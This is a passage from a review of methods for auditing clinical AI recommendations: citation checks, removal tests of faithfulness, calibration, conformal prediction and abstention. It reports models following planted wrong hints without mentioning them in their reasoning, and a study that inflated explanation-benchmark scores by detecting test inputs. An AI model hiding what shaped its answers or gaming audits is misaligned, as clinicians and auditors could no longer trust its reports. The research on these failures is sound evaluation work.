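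Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task, but the comparison gives the software an advantage. VeriFact was scored on its agreement with a settled answer, while clinicians were scored on their agreement with one another, so an error by either clinician could lower their score. If there were only two labels and clinicians erred independently, clinicians who agreed with each other 84.7% of the time would each match the true label about 92% of the time, close to VeriFact's result. It is safer to conclude that VeriFact is about as good as a clinician, which is useful given how long the manual work took.

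VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors. Even with "not supported" and "not addressed" merged into one label, it agreed with the final labels on 79% of statements. Doctors know things that are not in the available notes, such as what a patient told them at the bedside, so the notes contain no evidence for some of their true statements. A doctor who edits a model's draft may add statements like these too.

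Splitting the text also introduces errors. One summary listed several tests and then several conditions they had ruled out, and the software turned this into the statement that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot show. In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) had several models split 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems and found large differences, with Llama 3 producing fewer and less consistent facts than Gemini. If the splitting step drops a claim, no later step will check it. VeriFact also cannot detect when a summary omits an important fact.

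### Joining the two kinds of evidence

A rule-based system can supply the patient evidence, the medical evidence and the step between them. Das and colleagues use a separate knowledge graph (a store of medical concepts and the relations between them) for each of dengue, malaria and influenza. Their program turns the patient's data into facts of fixed kinds, such as "this finding is on record" or "nobody has measured this", and applies rules to them. It recommends a confirmatory test only if the finding is critical for the disease, nobody has measured it, and a clinician-reviewed list allows the test for that disease. The program stores each step's premises, rule, conclusion and reason, so a reviewer can trace the recommendation to both the patient's data and the medical source.

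To test their checking software, the team planted 450 faults in these records, such as a rule that does not exist or an action missing from the approved list. The software caught all of them, but they were of only five kinds, which the team had chosen itself. The stored steps are also incomplete, since some list at most eight findings and one omits a condition that the program had tested. The larger limitation is that the program has only seven pairings of a finding with a confirmatory test, and people have to write and review every further one.

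Language models can attempt almost any case, but they are poor at stating how the evidence supports their claims. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, the real laboratory reports came without a stated clinical problem. On average, the ten models earned 77% of the points for identifying the relevant facts about the patient, 16.5% for stating the right rule and naming a source for it, and 16% for the recommendation. Every model scored higher for applying rules than for stating and sourcing them, so the models probably used some rules correctly without citing them. A clinician would have to find the sources for those rules.

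### What automatic judges get wrong

Many of these figures depend on a language model to judge whether a passage supports a claim. Zhang and colleagues had two members of their team label 70 pairs of claims and quotes without seeing the judge's labels. Both agreed with the judge on all 30 pairs it had labeled fully supported, but they also gave that label to four or five of the 30 it had labeled partly supported. On this small sample, the judge's mistakes made the evaluated models look slightly worse than they were.

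Changing the judge had a larger effect. The main judge rated 73.5% of the claims that Gemini 3.8 Flash had backed with verbatim quotes as fully supported, while a second judge, Grok 4.3, gave that rating to 53.6%. The top four models ranked in the same order under both judges. Such scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating what share of claims a hospital can rely on.

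Judges are least reliable on unsupported claims, where a warning would be most useful. VeriFact recognized supported statements well but often confused "not supported", which covers contradictions, with "not addressed". A clinician would correct an error in the first case and look for a missing source in the second. The clinicians also had trouble with "not supported", agreeing only about a third of the time when at least one of them had chosen it.

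Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared their automatic grader with three physicians on 1,296 judgements. The grader's F1 score, which gave equal weight to the criteria an answer met and those it failed, was 0.93 overall but 0.85 on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly. The physicians also disagreed most on that question. In this benchmark, every criterion that states a medical claim links to the passage that justifies it, so an outsider who doubts a grade can at least look up its basis.

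### When the record is wrong

All these methods rely on the patient's record being correct. Chung and colleagues note that records contain errors from misdiagnosis, miscommunication and copying outdated text. A later correction may not help, because the old note stays in the file and a search can still retrieve it. A verbatim quote from that note will match perfectly, and a sentence number will lead to a real sentence, even though the note is wrong. In a rule-based program, an entry that wrongly shows a finding as already measured could prevent a test the patient needs.

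Copying is a particular problem for software that searches for support, because each copy looks like another piece of evidence. In one published example, VeriFact labelled a patient's history of COPD as supported, and its explanation pointed to multiple entries by both nurses and physicians. Nothing suggests that this diagnosis was wrong, but a copied guess, like the "COPD?" that lost its question mark, could have produced the same label and explanation.

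## Whether the cited evidence is what produced the recommendation

Even if the record is right, the guideline is current and the cited passage supports the claim, the recommendation may not be based on that passage, because a language model may answer from what it learned in training and then attach a passage that fits. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document was among those the system retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. A reader can check the first two conditions, but testing the third requires an experiment on the model.

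Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, showed that a few copied words can change which source a model cites. They asked a small open model who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of that answer into a passage about a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the Ledger article was still provided. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the planted words moved the citation to the altered passage for 9 to 15% of the claims. On a fourth set, based on web pages, they did so for 3%.

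A version of this experiment shows why such tests need an unedited comparison. The planted words went into passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, so the citation rate without them was 100%. With the planted words, the model cited those passages 79 to 90% of the time, which would look alarming without the comparison.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations moved about as often as the original model's, so this training had not made them noticeably more faithful. The experiment shows that matching words can steer a citation, but not that the answers came from memory, since a model could take the answer from the Ledger article and then attach the wrong label.

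Answering and citing seem to be partly separate processes, at least in the small model Llama-3.1-8B on questions about single facts. Van Dort and Heuss swapped signals between two runs of the model, one with a relevant document and one with an irrelevant one. They found that the decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The signals at the point where the model produces its answer were not among the most decisive. Amplifying by 20% the components that favour citation restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. If clinical systems work the same way, a passage about apixaban could be cited merely because the question names the drug.

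### Two tests: keep the evidence, or remove it

The standard tests alter the input and measure how much the output changes. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that mark the passages behind their answers, defines these tests using *p*(*x*), the probability that the model gives to its original answer when it has the whole input *x*, and *r*, the cited evidence.

Sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone)

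Comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)

If the cited evidence is enough to produce the answer, the answer's probability hardly changes when the model is given only that evidence, so a good sufficiency score is close to zero. If the model needed the evidence, removing it lowers the probability, so a good comprehensiveness score is high. Comprehensiveness concerns what the model used, whereas completeness, one of the five tests for a link, concerns what a clinician would have needed to see.

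In this invented example, a system gives a patient a 0.90 probability of pancreatitis, inflammation of the pancreas. It cites high levels of lipase and amylase, two enzymes that an inflamed pancreas releases into the blood.

| What the model receives | Probability of pancreatitis |
|---|---|
| The whole record | 0.90 |
| Only lipase and amylase | 0.85 |
| Everything except lipase | 0.88 |
| Everything except amylase | 0.89 |
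| Everything except both | 0.35 |

Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, so the citation passes both tests. But if an auditor removed one enzyme result at a time, the probability would fall by only 0.02 or 0.01, because the other result would keep it high. The auditor might then conclude that the system had used neither result.

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring each item by the information it adds to everything else in the input. Two identical items both score zero by design, so that repeating a statement doesn't make it look more important. But if five notes repeat the same guess that a patient has COPD, all five score zero, even if the guess determined the recommendation.

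The Shapley value, a method from game theory, handles overlap better. It averages a finding's effect over every order in which the findings could be added. In the example, lipase gets 0.28 and amylase 0.27, which add up to the 0.55 that the two contribute together. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value as a reference for dividing credit among cooperating agents, and reports that one-at-a-time scores collapse when every agent has a duplicate. The drawback is that the number of runs doubles with each added finding, from four for two findings to 256 for eight.

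### Cedar: accurate citations and undetected errors

Cedar predicts how diabetes will develop in children and adolescents. Palacios, Qi and colleagues built it on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tested it on stored records from Texas Children's Hospital (*Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records*, 2026). It uses the first 18 months of a patient's record to predict the probability of outcomes at 24 months, such as high blood pressure or good control of blood sugar. With each probability, it returns a table of cited findings that lists the visit, the value and the importance Cedar assigns to each.

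Overall, Cedar ranked patients by risk better than conventional statistical models did. A single prompt to the same language model did about as well, so the main benefit of Cedar's longer procedure is the table.

A program compared 70,246 cited values with the patients' charts and found four that did not match. It accepted any value within 0.5 or 5% of the recorded one, whichever was larger. For HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, a cited 7.3% would match a recorded 6.9%, even though the study defines good control as under 7%. The check is therefore better at ruling out invented results than small errors.

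The team then reran Cedar on 110 records with parts of the input hidden, using modified versions of both tests. They define sufficiency as 1 minus the size of the change in the probability when only the cited findings remain, so a higher score is better. They define comprehensiveness as the share of cited findings that, when removed one at a time, change the probability by at least 0.10.

| | Type 2 diabetes | Type 1 diabetes |
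|---|---|---|
| Records tested | 70 | 40 |
| Cited findings | 2,050 | 1,046 |
| Sufficiency | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.08 | 0.05 |

A sufficiency of 0.95 means that the probability moved by 0.05 on average when Cedar had only the cited findings. But Cedar cited about 29 findings per record in type 2 diabetes, and Palacios and colleagues acknowledge that removing them all would take away most of the input. Keeping only those findings should therefore leave most predictions nearly unchanged, even if the citations are unfaithful.

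The low comprehensiveness could mean that the findings overlap, as the two enzymes do, or that Cedar did not rely on most of them. To find out which, the team hid the findings in groups, starting with those that Cedar had marked as most important. Hiding the top finding moved the probability by 0.11 on average, and hiding the top ten moved it by 0.32. Hiding ten findings picked at random from the patient's available data moved it by 0.065, about a fifth as much as the top ten. This is good evidence that Cedar relied on the top ten as a group, but it does not establish that the other citations, nearly 20 per record, had any effect.

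Two study authors who specialize in childhood diabetes also reviewed 63 cases. They read Cedar's table and reasoning without seeing its probability or the patient's outcome, and named the prediction that the rationale supported. One specialist's answers matched Cedar's in 92% of cases and the other's in 89%. The sample deliberately included many of Cedar's errors, 31 in all. In 29 of these, at least one specialist reached the same wrong answer, and in 24 both did.

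The instructions explain part of this result, because they required the specialists to say which outcome the rationale supported, not what they would have predicted from the full chart. Cedar's reasoning was also not necessarily poor. It mostly assumed that the patient's latest known state would continue, and Palacios and colleagues attribute most of its errors to changes that could not have been predicted from the record. In such cases, a careful reader given a faithful account of the evidence will reach the wrong answer.

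A convincing rationale is therefore a poor check on the answer. Someone who reads only the evidence a system selected can notice that a conclusion does not follow from it, but cannot notice a finding the system left out. An auditor also needs the full record, or at least a search of it that does not depend on the system's selection.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many systems also write out their reasoning step by step, and researchers can test whether the steps affect the answer by removing them. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 exam-type medical questions, then blanked out one reasoning step at a time and ran the question again. Removing a step changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

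That figure probably understates how much the reasoning mattered, because removing one step at a time has the same weakness as removing one enzyme at a time. The team also found that removing a step corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones. But each model had answered only 8 to 14 questions wrong, so this comparison rests on few cases.

Their experiment with hints is more persuasive. When the team added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer, the models chose that option 74 to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half the cases, and the other two models almost never did. In a clinic, a referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis could have the same effect, and the written reasoning might not show it.

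*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes this test of faithfulness and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation can omit one influence and still describe others correctly, but the omission matters a great deal in an audit if that influence changed the answer. An auditor also has no reasoning to check if the model doesn't write down its steps.

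*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) concludes that graders cannot score faithfulness from the written output alone, so assessing it calls for a separate study that changes the input.

### Decision2Care: replay in place of explanation

Bao and colleagues built Decision2Care, the agent that records probabilities instead of writing prose, from a decision model that returns the probabilities and a controller that applies fixed rules to them. The decision model can be asked for the probability of each named option in a list, such as possible diagnoses, or for the probability that a statement is true, such as that a certain test is needed now.

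The controller carries out the most probable action and orders a test if the test's probability reaches 0.5. An average case took 233 questions. The log contains each question, the patient information available at that point, the probabilities and the rule the controller applied. A reviewer can so remove a result and ask the same question again, if the hospital has kept the inputs and the same version of the model.

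The team compared Decision2Care with MIRA-v2, a text-based agent, on the 546 stored admissions, which covered 12 diseases. They ran MIRA-v2 with three language models.

| | Decision2Care | MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses (%) | 86.5 | 86.1 | 89.9 | 91.7 |
| Median time per case (seconds) | 2.2 | 92.7 | 92.4 | 100.1 |
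| Cost per case (US$) | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.127 | 0.146 |

With Decision2Care, the team could rebuild every final chart without one source of evidence and ask for the diagnosis again. A hospital could also rerun a text-based agent, but each run takes a minute and a half, so testing many removals on many patients would be slow and costly.

In the 37 pancreatitis admissions that had lipase and amylase results, removing both lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points, while removing any other source made no difference. Removing the two enzymes together was important because either might have substituted for the other. Across all diseases, among cases that had the relevant reports, removing CT reports lowered accuracy by 24 points and removing ultrasound reports lowered it by 16. Removing routine blood tests, vital signs or the physical examination changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points. These sources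 may still have mattered, because other parts of the chart could contain much of the same information.

Replay can also help explain a single error. In one run, Decision2Care made 71 wrong diagnoses but gave only four a confidence of 0.70 or more. In each of the four, confidence jumped from below 0.50 to above 0.70 when one imaging report arrived. Without that report, the agent reached the recorded diagnosis in three of the four.

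The fourth patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones. An ultrasound report called the findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis" (gallbladder inflammation), and the agent adopted that as the diagnosis. It had not ordered any pancreatic enzyme tests. When the team added the patient's lipase result, the agent kept its diagnosis, but its confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to send the case to a clinician.

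One of the other three may not be a clinical error. A CT scan the day after a gallbladder removal showed bleeding in the abdomen. The agent gave the bleeding as the diagnosis, while the hospital had recorded the gallbladder inflammation that led to the operation.

The team could identify the decisive evidence from these replays but not from reading Cedar's rationales. However, it already knew that the four diagnoses were wrong. A sudden jump is not in itself a warning sign, because the chest scan of the patient with a pulmonary embolism caused a jump toward the correct diagnosis. Replay is therefore better suited to investigating known errors than to finding new ones.

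The design also gives up several things:

- **Reasons.** The log can establish that lipase changed the diagnosis, but it does not explain why lipase matters or cite a guideline that says so. The reviewer has to supply that step.
- **Open-ended suggestions.** The decision model scores only the options on its menus. This prevents it from inventing a test, but also from proposing one that nobody has listed.
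- **Some accuracy.** Decision2Care was significantly less accurate than MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 5. More than half of the gap came from gallbladder inflammation, and two other decision models did better on that disease with the same controller, so the design may not be to blame.

The decision model is still an opaque trained network. Replay shows how its probabilities respond to evidence, but not how the network calculates them.

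### What removal tests can miss

Removing evidence may produce an input unlike anything in the model's training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that the output then depends partly on accidents of training, such as the model's random starting weights. A change in the answer may therefore reflect the strange input as well as the missing information. This is less of a problem when the evidence removed is a laboratory result such as lipase, because many real patients have no lipase result. It is more of a problem if a doctor's note still discusses the removed result.

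Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs as well as complete ones, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six sets of texts. A hospital that buys a finished model usually cannot do this. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) notes that test results from a retrained copy would not apply to the model in use.

Removing a finding is also different from reversing it. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, give the example of "no chest pain". Deleting those words leaves the model without information about chest pain but does not indicate that the patient has any. Bao and colleagues tried a form of reversal by replacing the decisive results with normal ones, and Decision2Care's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 22.2%. An auditor has to choose whether to ask what the system would have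 done if nobody had run the test or if the result had been normal.

Findings can also work in combination, which one-at-a-time removal cannot detect. For two findings, Liao and colleagues measure the interaction as

*v*(both) − *v*(first only) − *v*(second only) + *v*(neither),

where *v* is the strength of the model's preference for a diagnosis. With the probabilities from the enzyme example in place of *v*, this gives 0.90 − 0.89 − 0.88 + 0.35 = −0.52. The large negative value reveals the overlap that single removals hid.

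Liao and colleagues applied this to five open models and 500 structured cases, with eight findings per case. They searched for interactions among up to three findings, and five medical reviewers judged a sample of 130 interactions. The reviewers considered 111 clinically valid. For example, evidence of pneumonia should make asthma less likely. They judged 11 invalid, including cases where the absence of recent travel raised the model's preference for asthma or for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease. Testing findings one at a time would have caught none of the 11, and testing pairs would have caught four. A clinician must still review the results of a full search, because sound diagnosis cannot be distinguished from a bad shortcut by the numbers alone.

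No single score can certify that a system's citations are faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues against judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful, since any explanation method will fail on some inputs. Good explanations can also score badly. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that even passages chosen by people do not necessarily score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two measures of faithfulness.

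Developers can also inflate the scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) did so by adding a component that detects the altered inputs used in the test. On a set of questions about clinical trials, comprehensiveness rose from 0.13 to 0.61 while the model's task performance stayed the same. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with this method. A hospital testing a supplier's claims could replace results with other realistic values instead of deleting them, since software can recognize a test much more easily from a missing lipase level than from an altered one.

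## How a recommendation can state its uncertainty

A recommendation can be based on sound evidence and still be wrong for the patient, so the clinician needs to know how much doubt remains and why. The reason for the doubt determines what to do next.

| Reason for doubt | Example | What the clinician can do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or old patient data | The only creatinine result is five months old | Order a new test |
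| A model outside its experience | A model trained on adults receives a child's record | Set the output aside and judge the case without it |
| Clinical ambiguity | Two treatments suit the patient about equally well | Compare the options with the patient |
| Weak medical evidence | The only studies are small and disagree | Look for better evidence, or choose a plan that is easy to reverse |

"70% confident" alone doesn't show why a recommendation is uncertain. Researchers often divide uncertainty into just two categories. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls it "aleatoric" when the case is ambiguous and the medical literature does not clearly favour one option, and "epistemic" when the model has seen too few similar cases. Uncertainty caused by an old blood test fits neither category well, since a new test would remove it without any change to the model.

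Language models often miss the first two problems in the table. Sui, Rosen and colleagues (2026), in *The value of doubt*, write that models often fail to recognize when a patient's data are too limited for a definite diagnosis. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes a test of 21 models on 29 written cases, in which the models were much better at naming the final diagnosis than at keeping several possibilities open. The article also covers BODHI, a framework that makes models ask for missing context. With BODHI, one model asked an appropriate clarifying question in 97% of cases, up from under 8%, but this was tested only on written cases.

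A model can receive data unlike its training data even when the patient is typical. For example, a hospital's way of collecting or staining tissue samples can lead a model to make a mistake with high confidence, according to Vanderbilt-Ingram Cancer Center. Its researchers helped develop TRUECAM, a program that detects such samples and leaves difficult ones to a pathologist.

### Certainty of the evidence and probability for the patient

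Medicine already has a standard way to rate how far to trust a body of research. Reviewers using the GRADE system rate, for each outcome, how certain they are that the estimated effect is close to the true one. The review *Treatment of radius or ulna fractures in the elderly* gives the wording of the four levels. "High" means the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" means the true effect is likely to be substantially different, with "moderate" and "low" in between.

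Evidence from randomized trials starts with a rating of "high". *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists five reasons for lowering a rating: risk of bias, imprecise results, disagreement between studies, indirect evidence (for example, from a different kind of patient), and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. Reviewers can also raise a rating, for instance when the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

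A GRADE rating describes how certain the evidence is about the size of a treatment's effect, not the probability that the treatment will help a particular patient. Suppose excellent trials show that a drug prevents a stroke in 2 of every 100 people who take it for a year. The certainty of the evidence is high, but the drug has about a 2% chance of preventing a stroke in a particular patient that year. A low rating means that the true effect could be well above or below the estimate, so it doesn't imply that the treatment probably fails.

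A recommendation needs to state separately how good the research is and how likely the claim is to hold for this patient. Turning "high-certainty evidence" into "95% confident" conflates the two, and no citation check will catch the error. Facts about the patient, such as "she weighs 58 kg", need no GRADE rating.

### Checking whether stated probabilities are right

We can only check whether "80%" was the right probability over many patients, because about 80% of the claims given that probability should turn out true. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. To measure it, researchers group cases by stated probability and count how many claims in each group were true. Here is an invented test with 200 cases.

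| Stated probability | Cases | True | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0 points |
| 50% | 40 | 14 | 35% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases:

(100 × 0.10 + 60 × 0 + 40 × 0.15) ÷ 200 = 0.08.

The best possible calibration error is zero, but a useless system can also achieve it. Of the 200 claims, 136 were true, so a system that gave every claim a probability of 68% would have no calibration error. A clinician could not use that system to tell a safe claim from a doubtful one.

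The Brier score penalizes such a system. It is the average, across all cases, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. The system in the table scores 0.198, and the one that always gives 68% scores 0.218.

### How well language models rate their own confidence

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, tested whether these estimates help clinicians decide which cases to check. They used the stored records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Each time a patient's drugs changed, GPT-5 mini decided whether a new "line of therapy" had begun or the old one was continuing. Researchers need this information to select comparable patients for a study.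 Clinicians had already judged the same drug changes, and their decisions served as the correct answers.

The model made 56 errors in 780 decisions and rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 for 96% of them. High ratings were reasonable on average, since 93% of the decisions were right, but the ratings hardly distinguished right decisions from wrong ones. The errors were concentrated in a few situations. Changes involving a stem-cell transplant made up 8.7% of all changes but 34% of the errors, often because the record was unclear about why the patient had the transplant.

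The team's alternative ignores the model's self-rating and counts how often clinicians have overturned similar decisions. The estimated chance of an error is

(*e* + 4π) ÷ (*n* + 4),

where *n* is the number of similar decisions that clinicians have reviewed, *e* is the number they overturned, and π is a starting estimate based on how consistently clinicians decide that kind of change. For example, if π is 0.4 and clinicians have overturned 2 of 6 similar decisions, the estimate is (2 + 1.6) ÷ 10 = 0.36. After 60 reviews with 20 overturned, it is 0.34, and the starting estimate hardly matters. A patient's score is the probability that every decision in the record is right.

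In a simulation, clinicians reviewed the lowest-scoring patients first, and the team measured how much review was needed to reduce unreviewed patients with errors to 5% of the cohort.

| Order of review | Share of patients reviewed | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.9% | – | – |
| Model's own confidence | 62.2% | 0.278 | 0.195 |
| Evidence-based score | 44.6% | 0.058 | 0.093 |
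| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% | – | – |

The model's own confidence ratings gave some indication of which patients had errors, mainly because patients with long treatment histories had more chances of an error and also received lower scores. Multiplying a patient's ratings together understated the chance that every decision was right. Six decisions rated 0.9 each give 0.53, but about 70% of unreviewed patients had every decision right.

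A real team would not know the true error rate, so it would have to stop when the estimated rate reached 5%. Under that rule, clinicians would review 56% of patients if they used the evidence-based score and 84% if they used the model's own confidence, so the score still saves a lot of work. But the method needs a steady supply of reviewed cases of the same kind, and the study covered only one disease, one model and a research task that involved no treatment decisions.

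Some designs would use a model's rating of its own confidence to decide whether the clinician sees its advice. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) is about improving these ratings for questions about medical images, and it illustrates this use with a threshold of 6 out of 10. With ratings like those in the myeloma study, that threshold would withhold almost none of the model's advice.

### Conformal prediction

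Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a probability. The set is built to contain the true answer at a chosen rate, called the coverage. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) describes this guarantee as "distribution-free", meaning it does not require the data to follow a particular statistical pattern. The guarantee also does not require the model's probabilities to be calibrated.

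Suppose a hospital wants 90% coverage from a model that diagnoses abdominal pain.

1. It takes cases with known diagnoses that the model has not trained on. In this invented example there are 19, though a real hospital would want many more.
2. It scores each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. If the model gave the true diagnosis 0.9, the score is 0.1. A high score means a bad miss.
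3. It sorts the scores and picks a cut-off, known as a quantile. For 90% coverage with 19 cases, this is the 18th smallest score, because 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. Say that it is 0.75.
4. For a new patient, it keeps every diagnosis with a score of 0.75 or less, which means every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.25.

If the model gives a new patient 0.55 for pancreatitis, 0.30 for gallbladder inflammation, 0.10 for an ulcer and 0.05 for a kidney stone, the set contains pancreatitis and gallbladder inflammation. If it gives another patient 0.92 for pancreatitis, the set contains only pancreatitis.

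If the new patient comes from the same population as the 19, the score for the true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The score is within the cut-off in 18 of those places, so the set contains the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time.

That reasoning fails if the new patients differ from the old ones, and the output gives no warning. *Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) demonstrates this with software that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The paper used three public databases, covering three cameras and three populations, and found that the guarantee could fail when the software moved to another site.

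Even where the coverage guarantee holds, it is an average over all patients. For example, a system with 95% coverage might produce a set of possible diagnoses for each of 1,000 patients. For 100 of them, the set contains a single diagnosis, which doctors act on at once, and 10 of those diagnoses are wrong. Among the other 900, the set misses the true diagnosis in 40. The overall error rate is 50 in 1,000, the promised 5%, but it is 10% among the patients whose doctors acted at once.

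*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) presents a method for correcting prediction sets so that, among the cases a selection rule picks out, they contain the true answer at least as often as promised. In its experiments on predicting the properties of drugs, the corrected sets met that target in every setting. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) points out that such methods typically give this guarantee only for the selected cases. A hospital also needs to know how often the sets contain the true answer for the patients it did not select, who still need a diagnosis.

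### StratCP: one guarantee for acting, another for deferring

StratCP, a method from Harvard, gives separate guarantees for the two groups. According to Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer*, the method works on an existing model's output without retraining the model, but it needs cases with known answers from the place where the hospital will use it.

First, StratCP selects patients for whom the prediction is reliable enough to act on. The hospital sets a limit on the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong calls among the patients selected. Suppose a model checks slides of brain tumours for a mutation in the IDH gene, which helps determine the tumour type. The hospital has 1,000 slides with known results and 200 new ones, and sets the limit at 5%. The figures below are invented to illustrate the selection.

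| Cut-off for the model's score | Known slides above it without the mutation | Wrong calls expected in 200 new slides | New slides above it | Estimated share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 1.0 | 40 | 2.5% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2.0 | 45 | 4.4% |
| 0.85 | 14 | 3.0 | 50 | 6.0% |

The expected number of wrong calls is the count of known slides plus one, as a margin of safety, scaled to 200. The best choice here is 0.90, which lets doctors act on the most patients within the limit.

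StratCP then builds conformal sets for the deferred patients, who are harder to diagnose than average. A cut-off based on all the known cases would produce sets that miss the true answer too often for these patients, so StratCP applies the same selection rule to the known cases and calibrates only on those it would have deferred. With a 95% target, the set should contain the true answer for 95% of the deferred patients. StratCP can also use clinical guidelines to group related answers, such as neighbouring stages of an eye disease, so that the set helps clinicians choose a sensible next test.

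On real IDH slides, where the error limit was 5%, 9.6% of the confident "mutation" calls from ordinary conformal prediction were wrong, compared with 4.6% from StratCP. In a test with 39 eye conditions, both methods stayed within the limit, but StratCP selected more patients on average (119 versus 98). *Act or Defer*, a related paper on health records, tested predictions of length of stay, pancreatic cancer and other outcomes, and found the largest gains for the rarer and more serious ones.

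Jin, Moon and Zitnik estimate in *From predictions to error-controlled decisions* that a confident call from an ordinary slide would save $1,650 and about nine days of laboratory time for each case of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They list trials in live care as future work. The 5% limit is still an average, now over the selected patients, so the risk can be higher for some of them. StratCP also needs a fixed list of possible answers, which a recommendation written in free text does not have.

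### When the system should hold back

Deferral of this kind is a form of abstention, in which the system makes no recommendation and passes the case to a person. LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 US prescribers, three quarters of them physicians, what an AI system that prescribes drugs should display when it hands over a case. They used two scenarios, one with a truly ambiguous case and one with a case unlike those the model was trained on.

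| Preferred display | Clinical ambiguity | Model ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options, with confidence scores | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient's data only, no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

The preference for abstention makes sense when the model has no relevant experience, since any suggestion could steer the clinician toward a guess. But it fell short of a majority, and some respondents wanted both. Two thirds said they would permit AI prescribing only if low-confidence cases went to a clinician. Most respondents came from a single university hospital system, and they judged short descriptions that made the source of the doubt clear. A real system would have to identify that source itself, and if it misclassified a lack of experience as ambiguity, it would list options with no basis.

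A system can abstain from part of an answer. *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Kan, 2026) describes a system that splits each response into claims and scores each one against the retrieved evidence. The evidence may support one claim, support another only under certain conditions, and contradict a third, so the system can keep the first and qualify or drop the others.

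*Evidence-Graded Decision Authorization for Safe Clinical AI* proposes a similar limit on how strong a claim may be. The system extracts the evidence in the case, assesses whether it is sufficient, and then applies rules for that field of medicine to decide which claims it may make. In a hypothetical case where a mammogram shows a suspicious lump, the system might be allowed to say "this needs a biopsy", but not "this is cancer" until the biopsy result is available.

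The test used 60 breast cancer cases, each fixed at a single decision point, and compared the proposal with a language model alone and a language model with retrieval.

| | Model alone | With retrieval | With authorization rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified inferences | 48.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Appropriate refusals | 56.9% | 56.9% | 95.0% |
| Factually correct | 69.8% | 74.5% | 96.4% |

Retrieval gave the model more information but did not stop it from going beyond the evidence. The result for the rules is less surprising, because the test rewarded the same restraint the rules enforce. A language model calibrated against experts graded all 1,260 outputs. The test covered only one disease, for which people could write the rules in advance. It did not measure whether patients would do better or how much useful advice the rules would block.

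### How likely is it that the apixaban dose is already wrong?

The woman in the apixaban example has a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, and at 1.5 the US label would halve her dose. The result is a single measurement of a level that moves up and down even when the kidneys are stable. Thöni, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Biological variation and reference change value of the estimated glomerular filtration rate*, combined 37 studies and found that a person's creatinine typically varies by 5.2% around its usual level. Laboratory error adds to this, and was 2.5% in the laboratory described in *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*. Together they give

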